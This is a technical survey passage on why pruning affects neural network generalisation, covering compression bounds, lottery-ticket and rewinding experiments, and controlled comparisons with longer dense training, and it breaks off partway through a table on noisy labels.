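The minimum description length principle favours the model that gives the shortest total message, counting both the model and the corrections to its mistakes. Listing the 60,000 labels takes about 199,000 bits. Describing the dense network at 5 bits a weight takes nearly seven times as many bits as the list, and describing the pruned network takes about half as many. The pruned network must therefore have captured some regularity in the digits. The dense network may have done so too, but this encoding is too long to show it.

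### Better ways of describing a network

PAC-Bayes bounds refine the counting argument. One assigns a probability to every possible network before seeing the data, and a network with probability P then takes log₂(1/P) bits to describe. Fewer bits can be enough when many nearby settings of the weights work equally well, because the description doesn't have to specify exactly which one. A weight in a flat direction needs less precision than one in a sharp direction, so flat minima can have shorter descriptions.

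Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, found a reason why trained networks compress well. They added random noise, 10% as large as the input, to the input of one layer of a trained image network, and the noise faded rapidly as it passed through later layers. Compressing a layer introduces a similar disturbance, so the network can tolerate coarse compression. Their generalisation bounds were orders of magnitude better than earlier ones based on the sizes of the weight matrices, and also better than bounds based on the number of weights.

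Zhou and colleagues obtained a bound for ImageNet in 2019 by compressing a network to 358 kilobytes through pruning and rounding its weights. The bound limited the error to 96.5%, compared with 99.9% for guessing among the 1,000 classes. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, improved on it by training networks in random subspaces, like those of Larsen and colleagues, and rounding the coordinates. A random seed can reproduce the subspace, so this method doesn't need to store a mask, and they found it more effective than pruning. Their compressed MNIST network took 0.38 kilobytes, or about 3,000 bits. The table gives the upper limits on test error in per cent.

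| Data | Guessing | Zhou and colleagues | Lotfi and colleagues | The same, starting from a network trained on part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90 | 46 | 11.6 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 100 | 58.2 | 16.6 |
| ImageNet | 99.9 | 96.5 | 93.5 | 40.9 |

The bounds in the last column are less informative than they look because they count only the bits needed to describe changes after the initial training, and there were often almost no changes. Lotfi and colleagues argue that such a bound does little more than measure the first network's error on held-out data.

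Their experiments also show that description length can change while the number of weights stays fixed. They compared a convolutional network with a fully connected one, each with 500,000 weights. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional network compressed further and had a better bound. It lost this advantage when they shuffled the pixels, which destroys the local structure that convolution exploits. When they shuffled the labels, neither network could fit them with a short description, and every bound rose to 100%.

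### Language models

Bounds for language models have developed similarly. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes how Lotfi and colleagues extended the compression approach in 2024 to losses that can take any real value. Their method, SubLoRA, combines random subspaces with LoRA, which restricts the change in each weight matrix to a product of two thin matrices. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) proves a bound that depends on the number of active features inside a model instead of the number of weights. The penalty for choosing those features from a larger set has the same form as the penalty for choosing a pruning mask.

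*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a dense network by recording how to train it. A "student" network uses a known random seed to generate a list of possible training texts. A "teacher" network, trained on real data, selects one so that the selected texts follow the teacher's own distribution. The student trains on the selected text, and the code records only that text's position in the list. Anyone with the student's starting weights, the seed and the recorded positions can repeat the training and recover the student exactly. When the two networks nearly agree, each selection takes very few bits to record.

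For language models trained on 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, this takes about 1 bit per weight, and the figure falls as models grow. The best earlier bounds used 4 bits. In the bound that Qiu and colleagues use, one part of the gap is C ln V, where V is the vocabulary size and C is the total number of bits times ln 2, divided by the number of training tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, going from 4 bits per weight to 1 reduces this part from 1.50 to 0.38, compared with a loss of 10.8 for uniform guessing.

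Lotfi and colleagues acknowledged that their bounds favoured smaller networks even though larger ones tend to generalise better. Under requential coding, larger networks had shorter descriptions at the same loss, even as the number of weights grew a hundredfold. Part of this advantage may come from the extra computation that larger networks use during decoding. The code also describes the student, not the teacher trained on real data. Still, these networks reached short descriptions without pruning, so having few weights is only one way for a network to be simple, and apparently not the best one for language models.

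### Whether a guarantee is a reason to prune

A compression bound applies to the final network, regardless of how it was found. In the MNIST example, the limit of 0.79 holds whether the 9,583 weights come from training a sparse network or from training all 266,200 weights and then pruning. The bound does not show that training the sparse network from the start would have worked as well, because that network might have ended with a much higher training error.

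A dense network can also have nearly the same guarantee without losing any weights. Arora and colleagues' theorem covers only the compressed copy of a network, but *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) gives bounds that also cover the original. The argument uses the margin, which is how far the score of the correct class exceeds the highest score of any other class. If compression changes the scores by less than the margin, the original and the copy make the same predictions, so a guarantee for one also applies to the other. When every training example has a large enough margin, the gap is at most proportional to K/m. For short descriptions, this is smaller than the square root in the simple bound.

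For example, suppose a linear classifier's weight vector and inputs all have length 1, and every training example has a margin of at least 0.2. Arora and colleagues compress such a classifier by keeping each weight with a probability proportional to its square and rescaling the ones they keep. On average about 200 weights remain, whether the classifier began with ten thousand or a million, and for any given input the compressed classifier will probably make the same prediction as the original. The classifier can be described with so few weights because it already separated the classes widely before any were deleted.

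If compressibility explains good generalisation, the dense network may already have the benefit before pruning. Under this theory, pruning could still help, but something other than the smaller number of parameters would have to produce the gain. There is also experimental evidence against size as the whole explanation. Bartoldson, Morcos and colleagues (2019), in *The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning*, found that the gain remains when the deleted weights return to the network.

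### When the mask is known

A few theories compare pruned and dense training directly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Why Lottery Ticket Wins?*, assume that the inputs are Gaussian and that a sparse network with one hidden layer produced the labels. The network being trained has the same number of neurons and an accurate mask, meaning one that keeps every connection the label-producing network uses and possibly others.

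Under these assumptions, the number of examples sufficient to recover the correct weights grows with the average number of connections kept per neuron, rather than with the number of inputs. With 500 inputs and 50 connections kept per neuron, a pruned network needs about a tenth as many examples as a dense one. If the labels are noisy, the error in the weights is proportional to the square root of the number of connections, so keeping a quarter of them halves the error. With fewer connections, the region around the solution where the loss is convex is also larger, and training converges faster.

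This result is the clearest theoretical support for the idea that pruning makes the landscape easier to optimise and improves generalisation, but most of the benefit comes from the mask, which specifies which weights are truly zero. A dense network has to learn this from the data. Zhang and colleagues prove that magnitude pruning can find an accurate mask, but only given enough training examples. Their method also starts from a special estimate of the weights that already lies in the convex region, so the theorem does not show that pruning helps training reach that region from a random initialisation.

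In one simulation, each neuron of the network that produced the labels used 20 of 100 inputs, so the true sparsity was 80%. With enough examples, iterative magnitude pruning lowered test error as sparsity rose towards 80%. Beyond that point, pruning had to delete connections that mattered, and the error rose.

### Training large and then pruning

Chang, Li and colleagues (2021) reach almost the opposite conclusion in *Provable Benefits of Overparameterization in Model Compression*. They prove that training a large model and then pruning it can be better than training a small one, even if the small one starts with exactly the most useful features.

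Suppose the label is 2a + b, where a and b are uncorrelated features, and the final model may use only a. The training examples are a = 1, b = 1 and a = 2, b = −1, and both have the label 3. Least squares on a alone gives a weight of 1.8, because the contribution of b acts as noise. Training on both features recovers the weights 2 and 1 exactly. Deleting b then leaves a weight of 2, which is the best possible for new data. Retraining on a alone would return the weight to 1.8 and make predictions on new data worse.

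Retraining after pruning can help when features are correlated. Suppose the label is 2a and a second feature, b, is always a copy of a. The smallest weights that fit are 1 for each feature. Deleting b leaves predictions half as large as they should be, and retraining corrects them. Chang and colleagues argue that features in real networks are correlated, which would explain why retraining usually helps in practice.

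One theorem covers linear models with many features and gives the exact error after pruning in the limit of many features and examples. One case corresponds to 1,000 features and 300 examples. Each of 100 features carries 25 times as much signal as each of the other 900, which together still carry about a quarter of the total. Training on all 1,000 features and then pruning to 100, using the saliency measure from *Optimal Brain Damage*, gave lower test error than training on the best 100 alone.

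The two theories disagree because they assume different things about the deleted weights. Zhang and colleagues assume that an accurate mask deletes only weights whose correct value is exactly zero, so training them can only add error. Chang and colleagues assume that the deleted features contribute slightly to the label, so including them during training improves the estimates of the remaining weights. The second assumption is more realistic because weights in real networks seldom have a correct value of exactly zero, although a linear model leaves out much else about those networks.

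Chang and colleagues also trained the image network ResNet-20 at different widths on CIFAR-10. They pruned every version to the same three sizes, about 28,000, 70,000 and 109,000 weights, and retrained the pruned networks. At each size, a network that started wide had the lowest test error. The number of remaining weights cannot explain this difference, because networks of every starting width were pruned to the same size.

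### Random pruning before training

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Pruning Before Training May Improve Generalization, Provably*, analyse random masks, which require no knowledge of the solution. They randomly delete weights from a two-layer convolutional network, then train it by gradient descent. Each example in their data has one part containing a signal in a single coordinate that identifies the class, and another containing Gaussian noise spread over all coordinates.

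With 150 neurons and 10% of the weights kept, about 15 neurons remain connected to any given signal coordinate, and the chance that none do is about one in seven million. Those neurons can still learn the signal at full strength, while the typical response to noise falls to about 32% (√0.1) of its original size. Mild pruning therefore reduces noise and preserves the signal, provided the signal is concentrated. If the signal were spread evenly over all coordinates, pruning would weaken it as much as the noise.

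Yang and colleagues prove that mild pruning improves an upper bound on test loss, but not that it lowers the loss itself. The proven improvement is also small, because it comes only from the term e^(−n²/p), where n is the number of training examples and p is the share of weights kept. With 100 examples, this term is already e^(−10,000) for the dense network. Their simulations are more persuasive. On noisy data, the dense network fitted all the training examples but generalised poorly, and mild pruning lowered its test error.

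Heavy pruning has the opposite effect. If only 0.1% of the weights remain, there is an 86% chance that none of the 150 neurons receives a given signal coordinate. Yang and colleagues prove that, at a suitably high sparsity, the network can still reach almost zero training loss by memorising the noise, while its test loss is no better than guessing. Here the network with fewer weights overfits more, contrary to the capacity argument. *Sparse Double Descent* (He, Xie and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments in which pruning also made overfitting worse.

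Yang and colleagues found that pruning before training on real images mostly preserved accuracy up to a threshold. A fully connected network on MNIST stayed competitive with its dense version up to 79% sparsity, but VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 did so only up to 36%.

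## Lottery-ticket experiments: retraining the survivors from an early state

VGG-16 tolerated far heavier pruning when the mask came from trained weights than when it was random, so a trained mask must contain information that a random one lacks. Researchers use lottery-ticket experiments to investigate what that information is. They apply the mask to the network as it was at or near the start of training, which discards most of what training did to the surviving weights, and then train again.

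### Iterative magnitude pruning

In the version that Frankle and Carbin introduced, iterative magnitude pruning (IMP) works as follows.

1. Give a dense network random weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network to the end.
3. Delete the smallest 20% of the remaining weights in each layer, or 10% in the output layer.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved values.
5. Return to step 2, keeping the deleted weights at zero.

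Three rounds of pruning leave about 51% of the weights, seven leave 21% and fifteen leave 3.6%. Finding a subnetwork that small therefore takes fifteen complete training runs, the first on the dense network.

The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a dense network with random initial weights contains a much smaller subnetwork that, when trained alone from those same weights, at least matches the full network's test accuracy in no more training steps. Frankle and Carbin call such a subnetwork a winning ticket because its initial weights happened to let it train well.

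They tried the procedure on a fully connected MNIST network with 266,200 weights, the same size as in the counting example above. With 51.3% of the weights kept, the subnetwork learned faster than the dense network and reached higher test accuracy. With 21.1% kept, it learned faster still, reaching its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the dense network. Test accuracy was highest with 13.5% of the weights kept, at more than 0.3 percentage points above the dense network's. With 3.6% kept, learning speed and test accuracy both fell back to the dense network's level.

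Frankle and Carbin then kept each mask but drew new random weights for it. The more weights had been pruned, the more slowly these networks learned. With 21% of the weights kept, a network restarted from its original initial weights reached its lowest validation loss 2.5 times as fast as one given new weights, and was half a percentage point more accurate. The faster training therefore came from pairing the mask with the initial weights that had produced it, not from having fewer weights alone.

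Nearly all the tickets eventually fitted every training example, as the dense network did, so their remaining advantage at the end of training, up to 0.35 percentage points of test accuracy, was in generalisation. The comparison does not control for the extra training used to choose the mask.

The gains were larger in three small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. At the point of lowest validation loss, the best tickets were 3.3 to 3.5 points more accurate than the dense networks, and the fastest reached that point 2.5 to 3.5 times faster. In two of the three networks, moderate pruning preserved or slightly raised accuracy even with new random weights, so some of the gain may have come from the mask alone. Pruning also helped networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step to reduce overfitting. Dropout raised the dense networks' accuracy by 2.1 to 3.0 points,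 and pruning added up to another 2.3 to 4.7 points, depending on the network.

Frankle and Carbin also offered a conjecture they had not tested about why dense networks train so well. A larger network contains more possible subnetworks, so it is more likely to contain one with suitable initial weights. If this is right, surplus weights help training by providing more candidate subnetworks, and deleting weights at random before training removes some of them.

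*Lottery Tickets in Linear Models* (Elesedy, Kanade and Teh, 2020) explains why it is reasonable to delete the smallest weights, at least in a linear model. If the features are uncorrelated and have the same scale, each trained weight is proportional to how well its feature alone predicts the labels, so the smallest weight belongs to the least useful feature. The paper also proves that when only a few features produce the labels, IMP keeps all those with large enough true weights if it has enough examples and stops in time. For example, with noise of variance 1 and 100 uncorrelated features, 266 examples guarantee with 95% probability that IMP keeps every feature with a true weight of at least 0.5.

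The theorem requires at least as many examples as features, so it does not cover overparameterised models. It also does not explain why the initial weights matter, because a linear model of this kind has a single minimum, which training reaches from any initial weights.

### Failure on harder tasks, and rewinding

Resetting the surviving weights to their original values failed on harder image tasks. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) measured this failure at very high sparsities. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

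| Network and data | Dense | IMP mask, original weights | IMP mask, new random weights | Random mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.3 | 98.2 | 97.5 | 96.7 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.7 | 88.5 | 88.8 | 88.6 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.7 | 90.9 | 91.0 | 89.4 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1 | 73.7 | 73.4 | 73.1 |

In the last three rows, the original weights did about as well as new random ones. ResNet-20 has 274,000 weights, hardly more than the MNIST network, so the number of weights cannot explain the difference.

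On ResNet-20, cutting the learning rate to a tenth made it possible to find winning tickets again, but it also lowered the dense network's accuracy to 88.8%, so the ticket's 89.0% matched a weaker baseline. VGG-16 lost less accuracy when warm-up was used instead, raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training. Its dense network reached 93.4% and its ticket 93.2%.

To fix this, Frankle and colleagues proposed weight rewinding, which keeps the usual learning rate and changes only the values that iterative magnitude pruning restores. It trains the dense network for a small number of steps, k, and saves the weights. After each round of pruning, the surviving weights return to these saved values instead of their random initial ones. When k was large enough, subnetworks of ResNet-20, VGG-16 and the ImageNet networks ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 all matched the accuracy of the dense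 networks. This supports a weaker hypothesis than the original, because the starting weights now depend on dense training as well as random initialisation.

### Instability analysis

To find out why those first steps matter, Frankle and colleagues devised instability analysis. They make two copies of a network at step k and train both to the end, using different random orders and random alterations of the training images. They then mix the two final networks weight by weight, taking a share α from one and 1 − α from the other, and measure the error for 30 values of α between 0 and 1. Instability is the highest error of any mixture minus the average error of the two trained copies. If the copies have errors of 8% and 10% and the worst mixture has an error of 45%, the instability is 36 percentage points. If it is below 2 points, they count the network as stable and the two copies as linearly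 connected.

Averaging the weights of two perfect networks can produce a useless one. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the correct output is the input itself. The settings a = b = 1 and a = b = −1 are both perfect, but their average is a = b = 0, which makes every output zero.

When the two copies separated at step 0, mixtures of the final networks did no better than guessing, except on MNIST, where error rose by less than a percentage point. All the dense networks became stable early in training, and their IMP subnetworks generally stabilised sooner.

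| Network | Dense network becomes stable | IMP subnetwork becomes stable |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | step 2,000 (3% of training) | step 500 (0.8%) |
| VGG-16 | step 1,000 (1.6%) | step 1,000 (1.6%) |
| ResNet-50 | epoch 18 (20%) | epoch 5 (5.5%) |
| Inception-v3 | epoch 28 (16%) | epoch 6 (3.5%) |

At these sparsities, subnetworks matched the dense network only when they were stable, and they became stable and began to match it at almost the same rewinding step. Rewinding to a later step also lowered training error, enough for the ResNet-20 and VGG-16 subnetworks to fit their training data perfectly. The poor tickets had therefore failed partly because training did not optimise them well.

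Random masks made training runs agree less, so the table does not show that sparsity by itself makes them agree more. The more weights a random mask deleted, the later the network became stable, and with enough weights deleted it never did. The two copies share all their weights at step k, so the test measures sensitivity to data order and augmentation and does not compare different random starts.

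How much the choice of mask matters depends on the sparsity. ResNet-20 could match its dense accuracy with a random mask as long as more than 80% of the weights remained. Between 80% and 13.4%, only IMP masks worked, and below 13.4% neither kind did. For VGG-16, which has more than fifty times as many weights, the corresponding limits were 16.8% and 1.2%. Stability and accuracy matched closely in timing over only part of the middle range, from 51.2% to 13.4% of the weights for ResNet-20.

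These results leave open whether stability itself makes tickets work. Maene, Li and Moens (2021), in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, changed stability directly by training on larger batches, which give less noisy estimates of the slope. With ordinary batches of 128 images, ResNet-20 subnetworks trained from their original random weights did no better than those given new ones. With batches of 1,024 or 2,048, the original weights did better without any rewinding, and the subnetworks were stable from the start. Results for batches of 512 fell in between.

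This is good evidence that the earlier failures came from noisy training rather than a lack of tickets in the network. It is not quite a clean test of stability, though, because Maene and colleagues kept the number of epochs fixed. Larger batches therefore also meant fewer steps, and all the networks ended closer to their starting weights.

### Better minima or the same ones

A ticket could train well because its loss surface is easy to descend, or because it starts near a solution that dense training has already found. In *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win* (2020), Evci, Ioannou and colleagues tested the first explanation by measuring gradient flow, the squared length of the gradient. Multiplying this by the step size gives an estimate of how much one small step will lower the loss.

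Sparse networks often start training where the loss is nearly flat, partly because their initial weights are scaled for a dense network. The standard recipe sets the variance of these weights to 2 divided by the number of inputs each neuron receives in the dense layer. If a mask leaves a neuron with 15 of its 300 inputs, the variance of its signal is only a twentieth of what it should be, and the shortfall multiplies from layer to layer. Evci and colleagues divided by the number of remaining inputs instead. In a small MNIST network at 98% sparsity, this raised test accuracy from 11%, about the level of guessing, to 90%. Some of the apparent difficulty of sparse training therefore comes from wrongly scaled initial weights. The correction did not improve the final accuracy of ResNet-50, which rescales its signals inside the network.

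Winning tickets also had poor gradient flow, both at the start and early in training, yet they learned quickly. Evci and colleagues therefore tested the second explanation. They pruned a dense ResNet-50 to 80% sparsity while training it on ImageNet, applied the resulting mask to weights from early in the dense run, and trained this ticket. It ended at a distance of 39 from the pruned network in weight space, compared with 216 for networks trained with the same mask from random initial weights. The trained ticket was also linearly connected to the pruned network, whereas the straight line from the pruned network to the randomly initialised ones crossed a loss barrier.

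Evci and colleagues also compared the networks' predictions. Combining several networks' predictions helps most when the networks make different mistakes, so the gain from combining them indicates how different the networks are.

| Five ResNet-50 networks at 80% sparsity | Average accuracy (%) | Accuracy of all five combined (%) | Images on which two of them disagree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets from one pruned network | 75.73 | 76.27 | 8.9 |
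| Same mask, random initial weights | 71.16 | 74.05 | 20.4 |
| Networks pruned after different random starts | 75.65 | 77.80 | 16.2 |

The tickets came from a pruned network with an accuracy of 75.60%, so retraining from the early state recovered that performance but hardly improved on it. The tickets agreed closely because they shared a mask and early weights from a single dense run. Pruned networks from different random starts, at the same sparsity, disagreed almost twice as often. The tickets' agreement is therefore not evidence that sparsity reduces variation between random starts. Establishing whether it does would require a comparison with dense networks.

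Maene and colleagues tested the explanation more strictly by trying to stop training from returning to earlier solutions. They added to the loss a penalty of twice the average squared cosine of the angles between the current weights and the solutions from earlier rounds. The penalty is 2 when the weights point in the same direction as every earlier solution, and 0 when they are at right angles to all of them. With this penalty, IMP lost its advantage over new random weights. Penalising similarity to the latest solution alone was not enough, because training then returned to the solution before it.

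The penalty had no noticeable effect on networks with new random weights. This suggests that it does not damage training in general, but the control is a weak test because these networks end up nearly at right angles to the earlier solutions even without the penalty, so the penalty is close to zero for them.

Maene and colleagues found that, when training was stable, the angles between solutions from successive pruning rounds were small. At medium sparsities the solutions were also linearly connected, but at very low and very high sparsities the error rose along the line between them. Evci and colleagues had proposed that tickets retrain to the same basin. Maene and colleagues conclude that they retrain to the same region of weight space, but not always to the same basin.

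Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022) found in *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that the mask from a successful round of IMP encodes a slice of weight space that contains a good solution. At higher sparsities, this slice intersects the low-error region that is linearly connected to the previous solution, and retraining returns to that region. When a round fails, the retrained network lies outside it.

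Training still has to find that solution from the rewound weights. Paul and colleagues tested how easily it does so by randomly changing the early weights by as much as applying the next mask would. Whenever IMP found a matching subnetwork, training from the altered weights also led back to the same low-error region. Training can therefore reach that region despite random changes of this size, provided the rewinding step is late enough.

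The flatter the region, the more weights one round can delete. Paul and colleagues calculated the maximum using Larsen and colleagues' formula. In the earlier example with 900 flat directions and 100 sharp ones, one round could delete about 89% of the weights at a distance of 1. If pruning left 200 weights, with 100 flat directions and 100 sharp ones, the next round could delete only about 50% of those weights at the same distance.

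Real networks behaved similarly. Their solutions became sharper as sparsity rose, the reverse of what the smoothing conjecture in *DSD* would predict, and the share of weights that one round could safely delete fell. This is why deleting most of the weights at once works less well than many small rounds. IMP slightly exceeded the theoretical limit in some cases, because the smallest weights tend to lie along flatter directions than randomly chosen ones. Retraining then produces new small weights for the next round to delete, whereas continued training at a low learning rate does not. In one CIFAR-100 experiment, Paul and colleagues adjusted the share deleted in each round to keep the pruned network inside the region, and reached the same sparsity in 7 rounds instead of 11.

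These experiments show that good sparse solutions exist and that training can reach them again from an early state. But dense training found the region first and supplied the mask, so the experiments do not show that deleting weights helped the search. Maene and colleagues conclude that IMP could not have found the existing tickets without dense training first. Evidence for better minima comes mainly from Frankle and Carbin's small networks, where tickets outperformed the dense networks they came from. In the main ResNet-50 comparison by Evci and colleagues, the ticket reached 75.75% accuracy and the dense network 76.75%.

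### What the early state has to preserve

In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) tested which properties of a ticket's early weights matter, using the MNIST network and small convolutional networks. They replaced the original weights with new random values, shuffled them within each layer, or set them all to one constant size with positive or negative signs. All three changes made the tickets worse. When they repeated the changes but gave every weight its original sign, the tickets trained well again. Even weights of a single size per layer did about as well as the original ones, so for these networks it was enough to keep the sign of each surviving weight.

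Freezing the deleted weights at their initial values instead of at zero made the networks worse, except at very high sparsities. Zhou and colleagues suspected that zero works because training was already moving most of these weights towards it. To test this, they froze a deleted weight at zero only if training had moved it towards zero, and at its initial value otherwise. This did as well as ordinary IMP at low sparsities and better at high ones. Applying a mask therefore makes some of the changes that training would make, which may partly explain a ticket's advantage at the start of training.

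Gadhikar and Burkholz (2024), in *Masks, Signs, And Learning Rate Rewinding*, show why training may need extra weights to learn the correct signs. They compare weight rewinding with learning-rate rewinding, which keeps the surviving weights at their trained values and restarts only the learning-rate schedule. Their simplest case is a single ReLU neuron with one input x, an input weight w and an output weight a. The correct output is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise.

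If w starts negative, the neuron is active only when x is negative, where the correct output is zero. Training shrinks its output, and positive inputs have no effect on the weights. If w starts positive but a starts negative, the output has the wrong sign, and training shrinks it towards zero without changing its sign. The neuron learns the right function only when both weights start positive, which happens in one random start out of four.

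If the neuron has nine more inputs that have no bearing on the answer, it is active on many examples where x is positive, whatever the sign of w, so training can change w from negative to positive. The nine irrelevant weights shrink towards zero, and pruning removes them. Weight rewinding to the start then restores the negative w, and the neuron fails as before, whereas learning-rate rewinding keeps the positive w and succeeds. Since a cannot change sign even with the extra inputs, learning-rate rewinding works for half of all random starts and weight rewinding for a quarter. Simulations with ten inputs agreed with this prediction. As with the ring-shaped valley in the theory of the loss surface, the extra weights let training get past an obstacle, and deleting them is safe only after it has done so.

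Gadhikar and Burkholz saw a similar pattern in larger networks, including ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Learning-rate rewinding changed the weights' signs mainly in the early rounds, while many weights remained, and then left them largely fixed. Under weight rewinding, the signs kept flipping from round to round. When they used weight rewinding with the mask and signs from learning-rate rewinding, it matched the accuracy of learning-rate rewinding, even though it still reset the weights' magnitudes.

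They also flipped signs at random to see whether training could repair them. With 30% of the signs flipped at 20% sparsity, both weight rewinding and learning-rate rewinding recovered on CIFAR-10, but neither recovered fully on the harder CIFAR-100. After a much larger disturbance at 83% sparsity, learning-rate rewinding was affected more than weight rewinding on CIFAR-100 and recovered slowly, possibly because too few weights remained to correct the signs.

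This suggests that helping weights change sign could make it possible to train sparse networks without first training a dense one. In *Sign-In to the Lottery*, Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) rewrite the weights in a form that provably induces sign flips during sparse training. The method improves networks pruned at the start, but they still perform worse than networks that begin dense. The flips it produces also differ from those in dense training, so it supplements the dense phase but does not replace it.

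Researchers can also search for a mask that preserves the dense network's behaviour. Arora and Teuscher (2025), in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, train the dense network briefly, freeze its weights and give each weight a probability of being kept. Gradient descent adjusts these probabilities to keep the sparse network's outputs close to the dense network's while holding the expected number of surviving weights near a target. They then keep the weights with the highest probabilities and resume ordinary training.

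With 1.44% of ResNet-20's weights kept, the new search reached 80.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 320 epochs of computation. IMP with rewinding reached 80.9% after 3,058 epochs, and the best of three standard methods for pruning at the start reached 70.2%. At 99.3% sparsity, the new search reached 74.0% in 7.9 minutes, while IMP reached 68.3% in 95.2 minutes. A dense ResNet-20 reaches about 92%, so these are not winning tickets in the strict sense. The results still show that finding a good mask does not require repeated training to the end, although the new search needs some dense training first, 7.5 epochs in this case.

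Arora and Teuscher also tried searching for subnetworks that maximise the length of the gradient. The search did lengthen the gradient, but the subnetworks performed much worse. This fits the finding by Evci and colleagues that gradient flow does not explain why tickets succeed. Matching the direction of the dense network's next training step also worked poorly, perhaps because the measure is noisy in very sparse networks. The results therefore support preserving the dense network's outputs more clearly than preserving its path through training.

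In ordinary networks it is hard to see which individual features a mask keeps. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, studied small networks that learn Boolean formulas, where the features are known in advance. A formula is true if all four inputs in at least one group are true. A neuron can detect a group by giving its four inputs positive weights, while neurons that count against the answer have one positive and three negative weights. The inputs first pass through a mixing layer, so these patterns become visible only after multiplying the neuron's weights by the mixing matrix.

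The table compares networks by the number of weights in the layer under study.

| Network | Weights in the layer | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, 16 neurons | 256 | 70.7 |
| Random mask, 32 neurons | 256 | 73.6 |
| Ticket from the original weights, 32 neurons | 256 | 76.7 |
| Dense, 32 neurons | 512 | 77.1 |

Spreading 256 weights over twice as many neurons improved accuracy even when the mask was random, so a sparse layer can be better than a narrower dense layer with the same number of weights. Using the mask from dense training improved accuracy by about as much again, bringing it close to that of the larger dense network.

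Before any sparse training, about 37% of the patterns in both the ticket and the randomly masked network were nearly correct, meaning that at most one of their four signs was wrong. But among the places that later held finished patterns, 69% were nearly correct at the start in the ticket, against 55% with the random mask. The ticket's mask had kept promising places that dense training found.

After retraining, the ticket had rebuilt 53% of the dense network's patterns in the same neurons, compared with 20% for the random mask. Some of the other patterns reappeared in different neurons, so the ticket did not have to preserve each feature in a particular neuron. Bebchuk and Shavit found that the dense network often lost promising patterns during training in neurons that already carried several others, so a good ticket needs features that can share neurons without interfering. Their explanation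 covers only small networks that compute Boolean formulas, and they leave open whether it extends to larger models.

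## Controlled experiments that separate weight removal from retraining and noise

A network pruned over many rounds differs from the original dense network in more than its number of weights. Jin and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs (passes through the training data). They then repeatedly deleted a fifth of the remaining weights, reset the learning rate to its value at epoch 10 and retrained. After ten rounds, 10.7% of the weights remain, but the network has also trained for about 1,660 epochs instead of 160 and gone through the learning-rate schedule eleven times. Each deletion also suddenly changes the network's outputs, and the surviving weights have to adjust.

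Longer training, a repeated schedule and sudden disturbances might each lower test error in a network that loses no weights. An experiment that isolates the effect of removing weights must either make these changes while keeping all the weights, or remove weights without making these changes.

### Longer training without removal, and removal without longer training

Jin and colleagues compared pruning with two controls. The first, extended dense training, uses the same number of steps and learning-rate schedule as the pruning procedure but removes no weights. The second trains a series of narrower dense networks, each four-fifths as wide as the one before, for the usual number of epochs. They ran each experiment with three random seeds on five networks: LeNet on MNIST, ResNet-20 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

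The table shows the test error in per cent on four of these, with the original labels. The pruned network is the one with the lowest validation error across the sparsities they tried.

| Network and data | Dense, ordinary training | Dense, longer training | Narrower dense | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 8.2 | 7.6 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 6.6 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.9 |
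| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 30.3 | 29.0 | 30.4 | 29.9 |

On ImageNet, the pruned network and the dense network trained for longer both had 23.4% error, compared with 23.9% for the narrower network. Jin and colleagues treat two results as matching if the average difference over the three runs is less than one standard deviation. By this rule, longer dense training matched or beat the best pruned network in all five cases. For VGG-16, every pruned network with more than 1% of its weights left, not just the one at the best sparsity, did about as well as a dense network trained for equally long.

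Jin and colleagues also tried other pruning methods, including one that deletes weights at random. With the original labels, the only result better than longer dense training came from iterative magnitude pruning with weight rewinding on MNIST, which reached an error of 1.5%, against 1.8%. They suggest, but did not test, that pruning mattered more there because the MNIST network had no other regularisation, meaning no other measure to discourage overfitting.

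Having fewer weights did not help these networks fit their training data, so the training losses do not support the claim that deletion makes the loss surface easier to search. The best pruned VGG-16 did reach a lower training loss, but longer dense training lowered the loss in much the same way, and narrowing the network raised it at every width that Jin and colleagues tested. The comparison with longer dense training is the stronger evidence, because a narrow network is only a stand-in for a sparse one of full width.

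*On the Generalization Improvement from Neural Network Pruning*, a 2021 workshop abstract, varied the rule for choosing weights, the pruning schedule and the learning-rate schedule separately, and found that each contributed little to the improvement in generalisation compared with the whole procedure. In the later results, by contrast, the retraining schedule accounts for nearly all of the improvement, at least when the labels are correct.

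### Wrong labels

The results differ when some of the training labels are wrong. Jin and colleagues randomly selected a fixed share of the training images and gave each a wrong label, drawn at random from the other classes. They used several shares for most networks, which produced 13 noisy benchmarks. These are the test errors for VGG-16, in per cent.

| Share of labels made wrong | Dense, ordinary training | Dense, longer training | Narrower dense | Pruned |
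|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 17.5 | 16.0 | 14.3 | 12.5 |
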